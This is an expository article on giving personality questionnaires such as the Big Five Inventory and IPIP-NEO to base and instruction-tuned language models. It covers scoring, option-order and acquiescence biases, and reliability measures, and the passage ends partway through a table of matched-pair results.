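# Personality Questionnaire Responses of Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models

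## How a language model is given a personality questionnaire

Personality questionnaires are lists of short statements that people rate for how well each one describes them. Psychologists combine the ratings into scores for traits such as extraversion or agreeableness. Since 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and several groups have compared a model's answers before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Before that training, the answers depend mostly on how the options are laid out and don't form a consistent picture. Afterwards, they tend to be steadier and to make the model look good. Whether this means that a model acquires a character only in this last stage of training depends a good deal on what text the researchers give the model and how they convert its output into a number from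 1 to 5.

### Base models and tuned models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) describes the training goal as the conditional probability of a word wₙ given the words before it, w₁ to wₙ₋₁. To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result.

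Given the text "Are you talkative?", a base model continues whatever document that looks like, which might be a scene in a novel, a forum thread or a list of interview questions. The procedure doesn't set up a party to a conversation, so "you" refers to someone in the document, and the speaker can change from one run to the next. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) gave the questionnaire statement "I don't talk a lot" to GPT-2, a base model from 2019. Its plausible continuations included one in the voice of an introvert and another in which the speaker wanted to make sure of being able to talk a lot.

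Post-training is all training after this first stage. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. They then apply preference optimisation, which makes the answers that raters preferred more probable than the ones they rejected, or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well on some measure. The result is an instruction-tuned model, or tuned model for short. It still predicts the next token, but its training examples come in a fixed chat format, with special markers that separate standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's turn and the assistant's turn. One recurring speaker fills the assistant's turn, so "you" in a user's question now refers to that speaker.

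### The questionnaires and their scoring

Most of the research uses tests of the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (trust, sympathy) and neuroticism (anxiety, moodiness). The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, has 44 statements, called items. Each completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", and the respondent rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The IPIP-NEO tests the same five traits with 300 items, 60 for each trait, and the respondent rates how accurate each one is. One item, for example, describes a preference for variety over routine. Serapio-García and colleagues gave their models both tests. They expected the IPIP-NEO to be harder for a language model because its items describe concrete habits, while the BFI relies on personality adjectives.

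The Short Dark Triad measures three unpleasant traits: Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). It has 27 items, nine for each trait, such as "People see me as a natural leader". The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures what a person holds important in life, such as security, achievement or the welfare of others. Each item briefly describes a person, and the respondent rates how much that person is "like me", using a six-point scale in the revised version that Serapio-García and colleagues used. Psychologists developed all of these instruments for humans, and Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, consider it unclear whether Big Five inventories apply to language models at all.

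A trait score is usually the average of the ratings on that trait's items, after the scorer reverses the ratings on reverse-keyed items. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item counts against the trait, so the scorer subtracts the rating from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1. In the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, for example, "is talkative" counts towards extraversion and "tends to be quiet" counts against it. A respondent who rates both items 4 gets a 4 and a 2, which average to a neutral 3.

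Reverse-keyed items offset a respondent's tendency to agree with everything, but only to the extent that the key is balanced. The BFI has 16 of them among its 44 items, spread unevenly across the scales. A respondent who answers 5, the strongest agreement, to every item scores 3.5 on extraversion and neuroticism, where three of the eight items are reversed, and 3.2 on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Openness has only two reversed items out of ten, so the score there is 4.2. The respondent appears especially open-minded, but the differences between the scores come entirely from the key. The Short Dark Triad offers even less protection because only five of its 27 items are reversed, according to *Short Dark Triad Personality Test (SD3)*, a page by the testing software vendor Millisecond. Answering 5 throughout gives an average of about 4.3 across all its items, so a respondent who simply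 agrees with everything appears to have strong dark traits.

### One item, from prompt to score

A person answers the first BFI item, "I see myself as someone who is talkative", by circling a number. To get an answer from a base model, researchers have to write a document that a number would naturally continue. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asks for a rating, lists the five options, states the item, demands a single number and ends mid-sentence with "My rating is", so the next character should be a digit.

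The model now assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some of that probability falls on the digits 1 to 5 and the rest on other continuations, such as a line break or the word "based". To compare the permitted answers, the researcher keeps the five digits and divides each probability by their sum, which gives the answer distribution:

p(k) = P(k | prompt) / [P(1 | prompt) + P(2 | prompt) + ... + P(5 | prompt)]

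The figures below are invented, to show the arithmetic for a base model and its tuned version.

| Rating | Base model, raw probability | Base model, rescaled | Tuned model, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Researchers commonly score such a distribution in one of two ways. Taking the most probable rating gives a 4 for both models. Averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, gives 3.35 for the base model and 3.94 for the tuned one. Neither method shows the largest difference between the columns, that the tuned model concentrates its probability on one rating while the base model spreads it over the whole scale. The item is not reverse-keyed, so its score is averaged unchanged with those of the other seven extraversion items.

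Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately, so that earlier items could not influence the answer, and took the most probable option as the response. They could read the probabilities directly for Google's PaLM models. Access to probabilities varied widely among the other models, so for those they used constrained decoding, in which software blocks every output except the permitted options and the model produces the most likely of them. This gives the same top choice but not the probability of each option.

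Researchers can instead let the model write a reply and read the answer from it. This works with any chatbot, including those whose probabilities are not available, and is closer to how people use them. To get usable answers, the prompts restrict the form of the reply. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a typical BFI prompt, which allows only a number from 1 to 5. The prompt in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) requires one of five exact phrases, from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly", and states that any additional character makes the response invalid. Even with such instructions, a model may give a long explanation or reply that it has no personality. *Augmenting Dialog with Think-Aloud Utterances for Modeling Individual Personality Traits by LLM* (2025) combines the two methods by using the scale point with the highest probability when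 the written reply does not open with a point on the scale.

A written answer is one draw from the distribution. The base model in the table might answer 4 on one run and 2 on the next, so it takes many runs to estimate the distribution that the probabilities give directly. Han and colleagues collected 27 answers per item from each model by crossing three system prompts with three temperatures (settings for how much chance enters the draw) and three repetitions. The two methods differ more seriously when the model writes some reasoning before its rating, because the rating then depends on that reasoning and the probabilities at the start of the reply are no longer a guide to it.

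### What the chat format changes

With an instruction-tuned model, the researcher puts the item and the scale in the user's turn instead of writing an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. The model replies in the assistant's turn, where post-training has had its strongest effect. The researcher can also vary the system prompt. Han and colleagues left it empty in one condition and used "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions" in the others.

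This makes the comparison hard to make fair. A prompt written as an ordinary document suits the base model but takes the tuned model out of the setting its developers trained it for. Chat markers suit the tuned model, but a base model may have seen few or none of them. Han and colleagues reasonably wrote separate questionnaire prompts for the two groups, but as a result both the model and the wording changed between the measurements. A cleaner design would run each model in both formats and report all four results.

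The prompt can also supply a persona, a speaker for the model to answer as. In one example from Serapio-García and colleagues, the "talkative" item comes after an instruction to respond as someone who blogs about salt-water aquariums, is allergic to peanuts and hopes to own a ferret one day. They combined 50 such biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five wordings of the answer scale, which makes 1,250 versions of each item. They did this because checking whether the items of a scale agree with each other requires answers that vary, as they do across a sample of people. But each score then describes the model speaking as one of the 50 personas, and averaging over them may not give the model's own default.

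### The first studies

The models used in the earliest experiments, in 2022, had no chat format and could not reliably follow an instruction to pick a number, so researchers rewrote the test to suit what the models could do.

Karra and colleagues replaced the rating scale with free text. They had each model continue each of the 50 statements in a Big Five questionnaire 30 times. A second model, a classifier, then judged whether each continuation fitted "extraversion" better than "introversion", and likewise for the other traits. They converted the classifier's probabilities into scores from 1 to 5. In a later revision of the paper, GPT-2's median scores are between 2.97 and 3.41, close to the neutral point.

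Karra and colleagues' most useful result may be from a side experiment in which GPT-2 wrote without a prompt. The trait scores of its text almost matched those of a sample from the WebText test set, a collection of web pages. They used this sample as a stand-in for GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI has not released. The distance between the two distributions was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the trait, where 0 means identical. When the questionnaire statements served as prompts, the distances rose to between 0.14 and 0.63. Karra and colleagues took the prompted text as the better guide to the model's own personality because they considered GPT-2's training text mostly factual, with little personality. A more cautious reading is that the statements, which are all about somebody's personality, made the text more like them.

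Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, turned a 50-item test into sentences with a gap, such as "I am {blank} the life of the party", and allowed five answers (never, rarely, sometimes, often and always). BERT, a Google model trained to guess hidden words, could fill the gap directly. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so they computed the probability of the whole sentence with each answer and kept the most probable. All the scores fell within 26 percentile points of the median in a survey of about a million people. Caron and Srivastava acknowledged that if one of the five adverbs is more common in the training text, the models would be more likely to choose it for any item.

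They put more weight on the effect of placing one completed item, such as "I am never the life of the party", before the test. This single sentence shifted the base models' personality scores roughly as its content would suggest, with a correlation between expected and observed change of 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2. Some of this was copying, because the added item also appeared in the test. With that item's contribution removed, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.40, still clearly above zero.

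In a 2022 study, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave GPT-3, the much larger successor of GPT-2, a survey of human values and the HEXACO inventory, which measures six traits instead of five. According to Serapio-García and colleagues, the answers followed an inconsistent pattern and their validity remained in doubt.

### Why the comparison needs matched pairs

To learn how post-training changes the answers, researchers need to compare two models that differ in little else. A matched pair consists of a base model and the tuned model that its developers made from it. Both have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores. In the later revision by Karra and colleagues, which lacks a matched pair, the tuned model GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 3.79 on emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) and GPT-3 scores 2.79. Tuning may well explain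 the gap, but OpenAI has not published the size or training data of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a change in either could have contributed.

Han and colleagues compared six matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. All have published weights and are small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The study also includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only in its experiments on behaviour, which use only tuned models. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't make the same comparison. PaLM was an exception because several of the researchers testing it, including Serapio-García, worked at Google DeepMind and could examine it with and without instruction tuning. Most of what outsiders know about how post-training affects questionnaire answers therefore comes from open models, many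 of them far smaller than the assistants people use.

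## Answers that follow the order and labels of the options

A response bias is a regular tendency to answer according to the form of a question instead of its content. In written surveys, for example, people choose options near the top of the list too often. Language models also have response biases, and in base models these can produce nearly all of a questionnaire score. Many models prefer a particular label or place in the list, which a researcher can detect by changing the order of the options. Some also tend to agree, or to disagree, with any statement at all. Reordering the options doesn't reveal that tendency, so the researcher needs to compare answers to statements with opposite meanings.

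### Measuring the effect of order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave models a question, a list of options labelled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer:". They calculated the answer distribution over the letters, and repeated this with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so each answer appeared next to each letter equally often.

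These runs show how often a model picks the letter A, whatever answer it stands for. For a question with k options:

A-bias = P("A"), averaged over all orders, − 1/k

A model that responds only to content picks every letter equally often on average, so its A-bias is 0. With two options, A-bias ranges from −0.5 for a model that never picks A to 0.5 for one that always does.

The same runs also show how often the model gives each answer, whatever letter it carries. This is the adjusted response:

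adjusted p(answer) = p(answer), averaged over all orders

Normalised entropy then measures how widely the probability is spread over the k answers:

H = −[p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ... + pₖ log₂ pₖ] / log₂ k

It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally likely.

Suppose two hypothetical models answer a personality item with the options "agree" and "disagree". The first gives the letter A a probability of 0.7, whichever option it labels. The second usually agrees with the statement, but agrees more often when "agree" is listed first.

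| | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of agreeing when "agree" is A | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Probability of agreeing when "agree" is B | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "A", averaged over both orders | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A-bias | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Adjusted probability of agreeing | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Normalised entropy of the adjusted response | 1.00 | 0.61 |

In a single run with "agree" first, both models appear to agree with the statement. The adjusted response shows that only model two does.

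A model that picks A with complete certainty in every order has an adjusted response of 50/50, so its entropy of 1 can be misread as uncertainty. A strong label bias can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would agree with probability 0.73 if the labels had no effect, which corresponds to log-odds of 1, and the letter A adds 4 to the log-odds of whichever answer it labels. The model then agrees with probability 0.99 in one order and 0.05 in the other, and the adjusted figure is 0.52. Averaging balances the effect of order but doesn't recover the original 0.73.

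### Base and tuned models on a census questionnaire

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied these measures to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The base models included GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the tuned models included GPT-4 and the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The questions were 25 multiple-choice items from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year.

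Before adjustment, the spread of a base model's answers depended far more on the model than on the question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, while the great majority answer "No" when asked if they have given birth in the past 12 months. Yet each base model spread its probability about as widely on one question as on the other. Larger models spread it more widely, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to put most of it on "A".

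After adjustment, the normalised entropy of the base models' answers was close to 1 on every question, regardless of model size. The differences between base models before adjustment had therefore come mainly from the labels and order of the options. The tuned models' adjusted entropy varied considerably from question to question, which means that the content of the question affected their answers. Their entropy still tended to be higher than that of the American population's answers.

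The A-bias, however, was about as strong in the tuned models as in the base models. Tuning added an effect of content without removing the effect of the label, much as in model two above. A tuned model's score from a single option order therefore reflects both effects, and researchers can't assume that the tuned model in a matched pair is free of the bias that makes the base model's score unreliable.

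The added content also did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of real people. GPT-4 came closest to the US population, but its adjusted response was nearer to the census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

In a further test on base models, the researchers shuffled the letters separately from the positions, so that "A" could label the last option. The bias towards the letter A tended to be stronger than the bias towards the first position, particularly in small models. The researchers suspected that this was because "A" often begins English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and small models then favoured "I". Using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, reduced the label bias somewhat but increased the bias towards certain positions, so changing the labels is no substitute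 for averaging over the orders.

These results may apply only partly to personality tests. A census question asks for a fact about a person whom the prompt doesn't describe, so an even spread over "male" and "female" is a reasonable response. That spread doesn't show how the same model would rate "is talkative". The label bias does carry over, since multiple-choice personality tests use the same kinds of labels. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also repeated the analysis on surveys of opinions and values, with roughly 3,800 questions, and obtained very similar results for models with published weights. These questions are closer to personality items because they ask for a view instead of a fact.

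### Reversed scales on personality items

The five points of a rating scale have a natural order, so studies of personality items usually reverse the scale instead of trying all 120 possible orders. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed option-order symmetry as a minimum requirement. If a test measures a trait, the answers should be the same whether the options run from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate" or the reverse. Earlier studies had found that people's answers meet this requirement. Song, Gupta and colleagues tested five base models with between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters on about 1,000 Big Five items.

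With options labelled A to E, none of the models met the requirement. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 3.60 on neuroticism in the original order and 2.38 in the reverse order, and 3.38 and 2.62 on openness. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 6, as expected if a model always picks the first option, because reversing the scale then turns every 5 into a 1. In the original order, the model chose "very accurate" for 98.9% of the items. Its averages still looked plausible beside human ones, because agreement with positively keyed items and agreement with reverse-keyed items largely cancel out. OPT-30B chose "moderately inaccurate" for 93% of the items, yet even the standard deviations of its scores were close to those of people.

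Song and colleagues then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the option texts, corrected for length. Reversing the scale now made almost no difference to the scores. But four of the five models chose "very accurate" for every item, so all four got the same score on each of the five traits, including 3.62 on neuroticism and 2.92 on agreeableness. These scores depend only on the share of reverse-keyed items in each scale. The models still chose the same option when the researchers left the statement blank, which shows that a model can pass a reversal test while ignoring the items.

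Song and colleagues also used the blank prompt to correct the scores. They divided each option's probability by its probability when the statement was blank, which removes the part of the preference that has nothing to do with the item. The answers became much more varied, so the statements must have had some influence on the original probabilities. But the corrected scores still depended on the order of the options, so they did not reveal a stable trait. GPT-Neo-2.7B, for example, scored 3.14 on conscientiousness with the original scale and 3.60 with the reversed one.

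Tuned models also fail the reversal test, though less uniformly. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Investigating the Applicability of Self-Assessment Tests for Personality Measurement*, gave 120 Big Five items to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 chat. The table shows some of their results for two prompts, one that labels all five options with letters and one that explains only what 1 and 5 mean.

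| Model and prompt | Trait | Original order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat 7B, lettered options | Neuroticism | 3.83 | 2.46 |
| Llama 2 chat 70B, lettered options | Openness | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Llama 2 chat 70B, lettered options | Agreeableness | 3.21 | 3.78 |
| Llama 2 chat 70B, ends of scale only | Neuroticism | 3.78 | 2.67 |
| ChatGPT, lettered options | Openness | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| ChatGPT, ends of scale only | Openness | 2.58 | 3.50 |

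The largest Llama model's scores were fairly steady with lettered options, where three of the five moved by 0.1 or less, but not with the sparser prompt.

One result casts doubt on whether the scores measure traits. With the lettered options reversed, Llama 2 chat 13B scored exactly 4.0 on every trait with no variation between items, which suggests that it gave the same answer each time. But the inventory contains reverse-keyed items, on which a rating of 4 becomes a 2 when flipped, so the published figures may be averages of unflipped ratings. They are still good evidence that order matters, since the same model's scores ranged from 3.40 to 4.12 with the original order.

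A stronger model had the same weakness a year later. *LMLPA* (2024) reports that reversing the scale changed 16 of GPT-4-Turbo's 44 answers on the Big Five Inventory, with the model set to avoid random variation. The weighted kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.40, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means chance-level agreement.

Gupta and colleagues also tried base models, but these continued the questionnaire with more questions instead of answering it. Comparisons that rely on probabilities can miss this problem, because a researcher can always rank the five options, even when the model would most likely have written something else.

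### When the first letter and the written answer disagree

For tuned models, too, the probabilities at the start of a reply can be a poor guide to the answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six tuned models 414 questions about public issues, each in ten random orders. They checked whether the most probable letter at the start of the reply matched the option the model chose in its written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 chat 7B and in 13.3% for the 70B version. The Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama models.

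Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The 7B model declined to answer about half of the questions, although an option letter might still have had a high probability at the start of its reply. Other replies began with a phrase such as "Sure". An example in the prompt could also distort the probabilities. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 chat 70B a sample question with the answer "C", C was the most probable letter for about 85% of the real questions, compared with 32% when the prompt had a strict instruction and no example. The written answers were spread more evenly.

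In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less from one order to another. For Llama 2 chat 7B, under the loosest instruction, the entropy of the ten answers was 1.19 when the researchers used the first letter and 0.41 when they used the text (not normalised; lower means steadier). Some of this steadiness may come from refusals, since a model that declines in every order is consistent. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), tested a wider range of changes to the prompt and again found the written answers of tuned models more robust than the first-token probabilities. The two methods were about equally robust only where they usually gave the same answer, as they did for Mistral.

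This weakens the census finding that A-bias is about as strong after tuning. That finding concerns first-token probabilities, and the bias in what a tuned model writes may be smaller. The bias doesn't disappear in written answers, though, since many of the ratings that ChatGPT and GPT-4-Turbo wrote in the reversal tests above changed with the order.

The choice of method also affects the comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Answer probabilities can be measured for both models but may misrepresent the tuned one. Written answers suit the tuned model, but the base model may not produce a usable one. A study that reports both measures for the tuned model at least shows how much that model's results depend on the method.

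### Agreeing with opposite statements

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Averaging over the orders of the options does not remove it, because a model that always chooses "agree" does so wherever that option appears. The Big Five Inventory has too few reverse-keyed items to cancel it out, as the example of a respondent who always answers 5 showed.

If r is the share of reverse-keyed items in a scale, a model that gives the same answer c to every item scores 3 + (c − 3)(1 − 2r). The table shows these scores for c = 4 (mild agreement) and c = 2.

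| Trait | Positively keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Score if all answers are 4 | Score if all answers are 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8 | 2 | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| Extraversion | 5 | 3 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Neuroticism | 5 | 3 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 4 | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 4 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

A model that always answers 4 appears curious and slightly outgoing, while one that always answers 2 gets the opposite profile. Neither model's answers depend on what the items say, yet repeating the test would reproduce both profiles exactly.

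The scoring method can also create or remove such a profile. If a base model's adjusted answers are spread evenly over the five ratings, every item averages 3, flipped or not, so all five traits score exactly 3. If the researcher instead takes the most probable rating with the options in one fixed order, the same model may answer 4 on every item and receive the profile in the table.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured acquiescence directly with a 50-item Big Five test. They flipped the reverse-keyed answers as usual and then calculated

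agree bias = average score on positively keyed items − average score on reverse-keyed items

Agree bias is the average score on items that describe a trait minus the average reverse-scored answer to items that describe its opposite. It is near 0 for a respondent with a consistent trait, and 4 − 2 = 2 for someone who answers 4 to everything. The average in a sample of about a million people was close to 0. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 each had an agree bias of 1.5, three quarters of the bias produced by always answering 4, and often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's agree bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of the people in the sample, but the difference from the human sample was not statistically significant.

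In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern across a larger collection of questionnaires, turning 39 psychological instruments into 693 yes-or-no questions. Most of the 15 models they compared gave the same answer in over 70% of cases when the researchers swapped "Yes" and "No" in the instruction. But when the researchers rewrote each statement to mean the opposite, 10 of the models reversed their answer only about half the time or less, which is no better than chance. Shu and colleagues point out that a model that always says "Yes" would do very well on the order test and fail the negation test. The five models that did better on negation, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were all tuned. But tuning alone was not enough, since neither of the two Llama 2 chat models was among the five.

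### Whether the biases resemble human ones

If models only reproduced the response biases of the people who wrote their training text, the corrections that survey researchers already use might be enough. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models share these biases, using 2,578 pairs of questions, each with an original and a changed version. Some of the changes are known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the options or starting with "Wouldn't you agree that...", and others are known not to, such as spelling mistakes. None of the nine models followed the human pattern throughout.

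The study includes the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Reversing the list of options shifted the answers of all three base models in the direction the researchers count as human. It shifted the answers of the two smaller chat models in the opposite direction and had no clear effect on the largest chat model. The agreement wording raised agreement by 7 percentage points in the 70B base model and by 11 in the 70B chat model, lowered it by 12 points in the 13B base model, and had no clear effect on the two smaller chat models.

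Overall, the chat models reacted less than the base models to the changes that influence people's answers, but more to spelling mistakes and scrambled letters. In 23 of the 29 cases where such errors had a significant effect on both a base model and its chat version, the effect was larger in the chat version. Tjuatja and colleagues therefore found no general gain in robustness from tuning.

Later work confirms that the direction of the bias varies. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several models and tasks in English, German and Polish. The models leaned towards "No" in English, the opposite of human acquiescence, according to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). The 2026 paper also reports its own tests of logical reasoning, in which some models had a strong bias towards "Yes" and others towards "No",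 including current tuned and reasoning models. The term "acquiescence" may therefore mislead, since many models have the reverse tendency. Reverse-keyed items help with either bias, as long as the scale has enough of them.

### Response bias in newer tuned models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) ran the most extensive recent test of personality items, reported in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire is well suited to detecting answers that follow the order or labels of the options because 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

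Their model of an answer has a trait part and a bias part. On a scale from 1 to 5, with θ for the trait and b for the bias:

average rating on positively keyed items: F = θ + b
average rating on reverse-keyed items, before flipping: R = 6 − θ + b

Half the difference between the two averages gives the trait, θ = 3 + (F − R)/2, and half their sum gives the bias, b = (F + R)/2 − 3. A model that averages 4.0 on positively keyed items and 3.5 on reverse-keyed ones has a trait score of 3.25 and a bias of 0.75. (The agree bias of Sühr and colleagues is exactly twice b, so this example matches the 1.5 that they found for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.)

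The equations also imply that F and R should be negatively correlated across a group if its members differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. The correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 among people, depending on the trait, and between +0.61 and +0.81 among the models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the models' correlations stayed clearly positive without them.

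These percentages describe differences between models, so a trait that all tuned models shared equally would not contribute to them. The models could therefore have a strong common profile and still differ mostly in bias. There is little evidence of such a profile, however, because the trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale.

Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as a person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice a person's on openness and extraversion.

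All 56 models were tuned, so the study can't show what tuning changed. If researchers gave the same 300 items to the base versions of the open models, they could compare θ and b within each pair and distinguish a change in the apparent trait from a change in the tendency to agree.

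## Whether the answers to one scale agree with each other

A trait score averages several items on the assumption that they all measure the same thing. Someone who gives "is talkative" a high rating should give "tends to be quiet" a low one, and should answer the other extraversion items consistently with these. Reliability is how well the answers to one scale's items agree with each other. Stability is a separate property, which is whether a score stays the same when the test is repeated. Psychologists check reliability before they interpret a score, and this check has revealed some of the sharpest differences between base and tuned models.

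### Cronbach's alpha

The most common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach set out in 1951. For a scale with k items, after the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed ones:

α = k/(k − 1) × [1 − (sum of the variances of the items) / (variance of the total score)]

The variances are taken across respondents. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. By the usual standards, a value below 0.50 is unacceptable, 0.70 is acceptable and 0.90 is excellent.

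Alpha can also be negative, and response bias alone can cause this. Suppose three simulated respondents take the extraversion scale of the Big Five Inventory, which has five positively keyed and three reverse-keyed items. Each respondent repeats a single answer for all eight items.

| Answer to every item | Positively keyed items | Reverse-keyed items, after flipping | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
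| 2 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 26 |

Across the three respondents, each item takes the values 2, 3 and 4, so its variance is 0.67 and the eight variances sum to 5.33. The variance of the total is only 2.67, because scores on the reverse-keyed items fall as the others rise, which cancels most of the change in the total. Alpha is therefore 8/7 × (1 − 5.33/2.67) = −1.14. If the respondents had instead differed in extraversion and rated the reverse-keyed items 4, 3 and 2, their totals would have been 16, 24 and 32, and alpha would have been exactly 1.

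When respondents repeat one answer, alpha depends heavily on how many items are reverse-keyed. They get an alpha of −9 on agreeableness and conscientiousness, where four of the nine items on each scale are reverse-keyed. On openness, where two of the ten items are reverse-keyed, they get 0.80, which the usual standards rate as good. Respondents can therefore get a high alpha on a poorly balanced scale while ignoring the items. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) warns that alpha comes out too low if the researcher doesn't flip the reverse-keyed items. That is true for respondents who answer by content, but for those who repeat one answer, the same mistake raises alpha to 1 on every scale.

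Alpha also rises with the length of the scale. If all items have the same variance and two of them correlate at r on average, then

α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If the items on a scale have an average correlation of 0.08 with each other, alpha is 0.41 for 8 items and 0.84 for 60. The 60-item scales of the IPIP-NEO can therefore have high alphas even when their items agree only weakly.

### Turning one model into many respondents

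The formula only works if respondents differ from each other. If a model gave the same 300 answers on every run, no item would have any variance, and alpha would be zero divided by zero. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore treated their 1,250 combinations of biography and wording as separate respondents, or response profiles. Each model answered 419 items under each profile, for a total of 523,750 ratings. Because the researchers used the same profiles for every test, they could correlate a profile's score on one test with its score on another.

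The study covers 18 models, six base and twelve tuned. Besides alpha, the researchers calculated Guttman's lambda-6, which reflects how well the other items on a scale predict each item, and McDonald's omega, which reflects how well a single common factor accounts for all the items. A scale had to reach 0.70 on all three to count as reliable.

Even a reliable scale may measure something other than its intended trait, so the researchers also tested its validity in three ways:

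- Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait correlate strongly. The researchers correlated each IPIP-NEO score with the matching BFI score and looked for an average of at least 0.60.
- Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits correlate less. Here the matching correlations had to exceed the others, taken without their signs, by at least 0.40 on average.
- Criterion validity means that a score correlates with other things that theory connects to the trait. In people, for example, agreeableness goes with low aggression and openness with creativity. The researchers used 11 scales of mood, aggression, values and creativity.

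All of these criteria are also questionnaires, so a model that answers questionnaires coherently could meet them even if its scores were unrelated to what it does elsewhere.

### The results for matched pairs

Six of the base models have a tuned counterpart of the same size. Each alpha range below covers the five IPIP-NEO scales. The discriminant gap is the convergent correlation minus the average correlation between different traits.

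| Pair (base / tuned) | Alpha, base | Alpha, tuned | Convergent correlation, base | Convergent correlation, tuned | Discriminant gap, base | Discriminant gap, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM / Flan-PaLM 62B | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.87 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 / Llama 2 chat 7B | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.59 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 / Llama 2 chat 13B | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.87 to 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
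| Llama 2 / Llama 2 chat 70B | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| Mistral / Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
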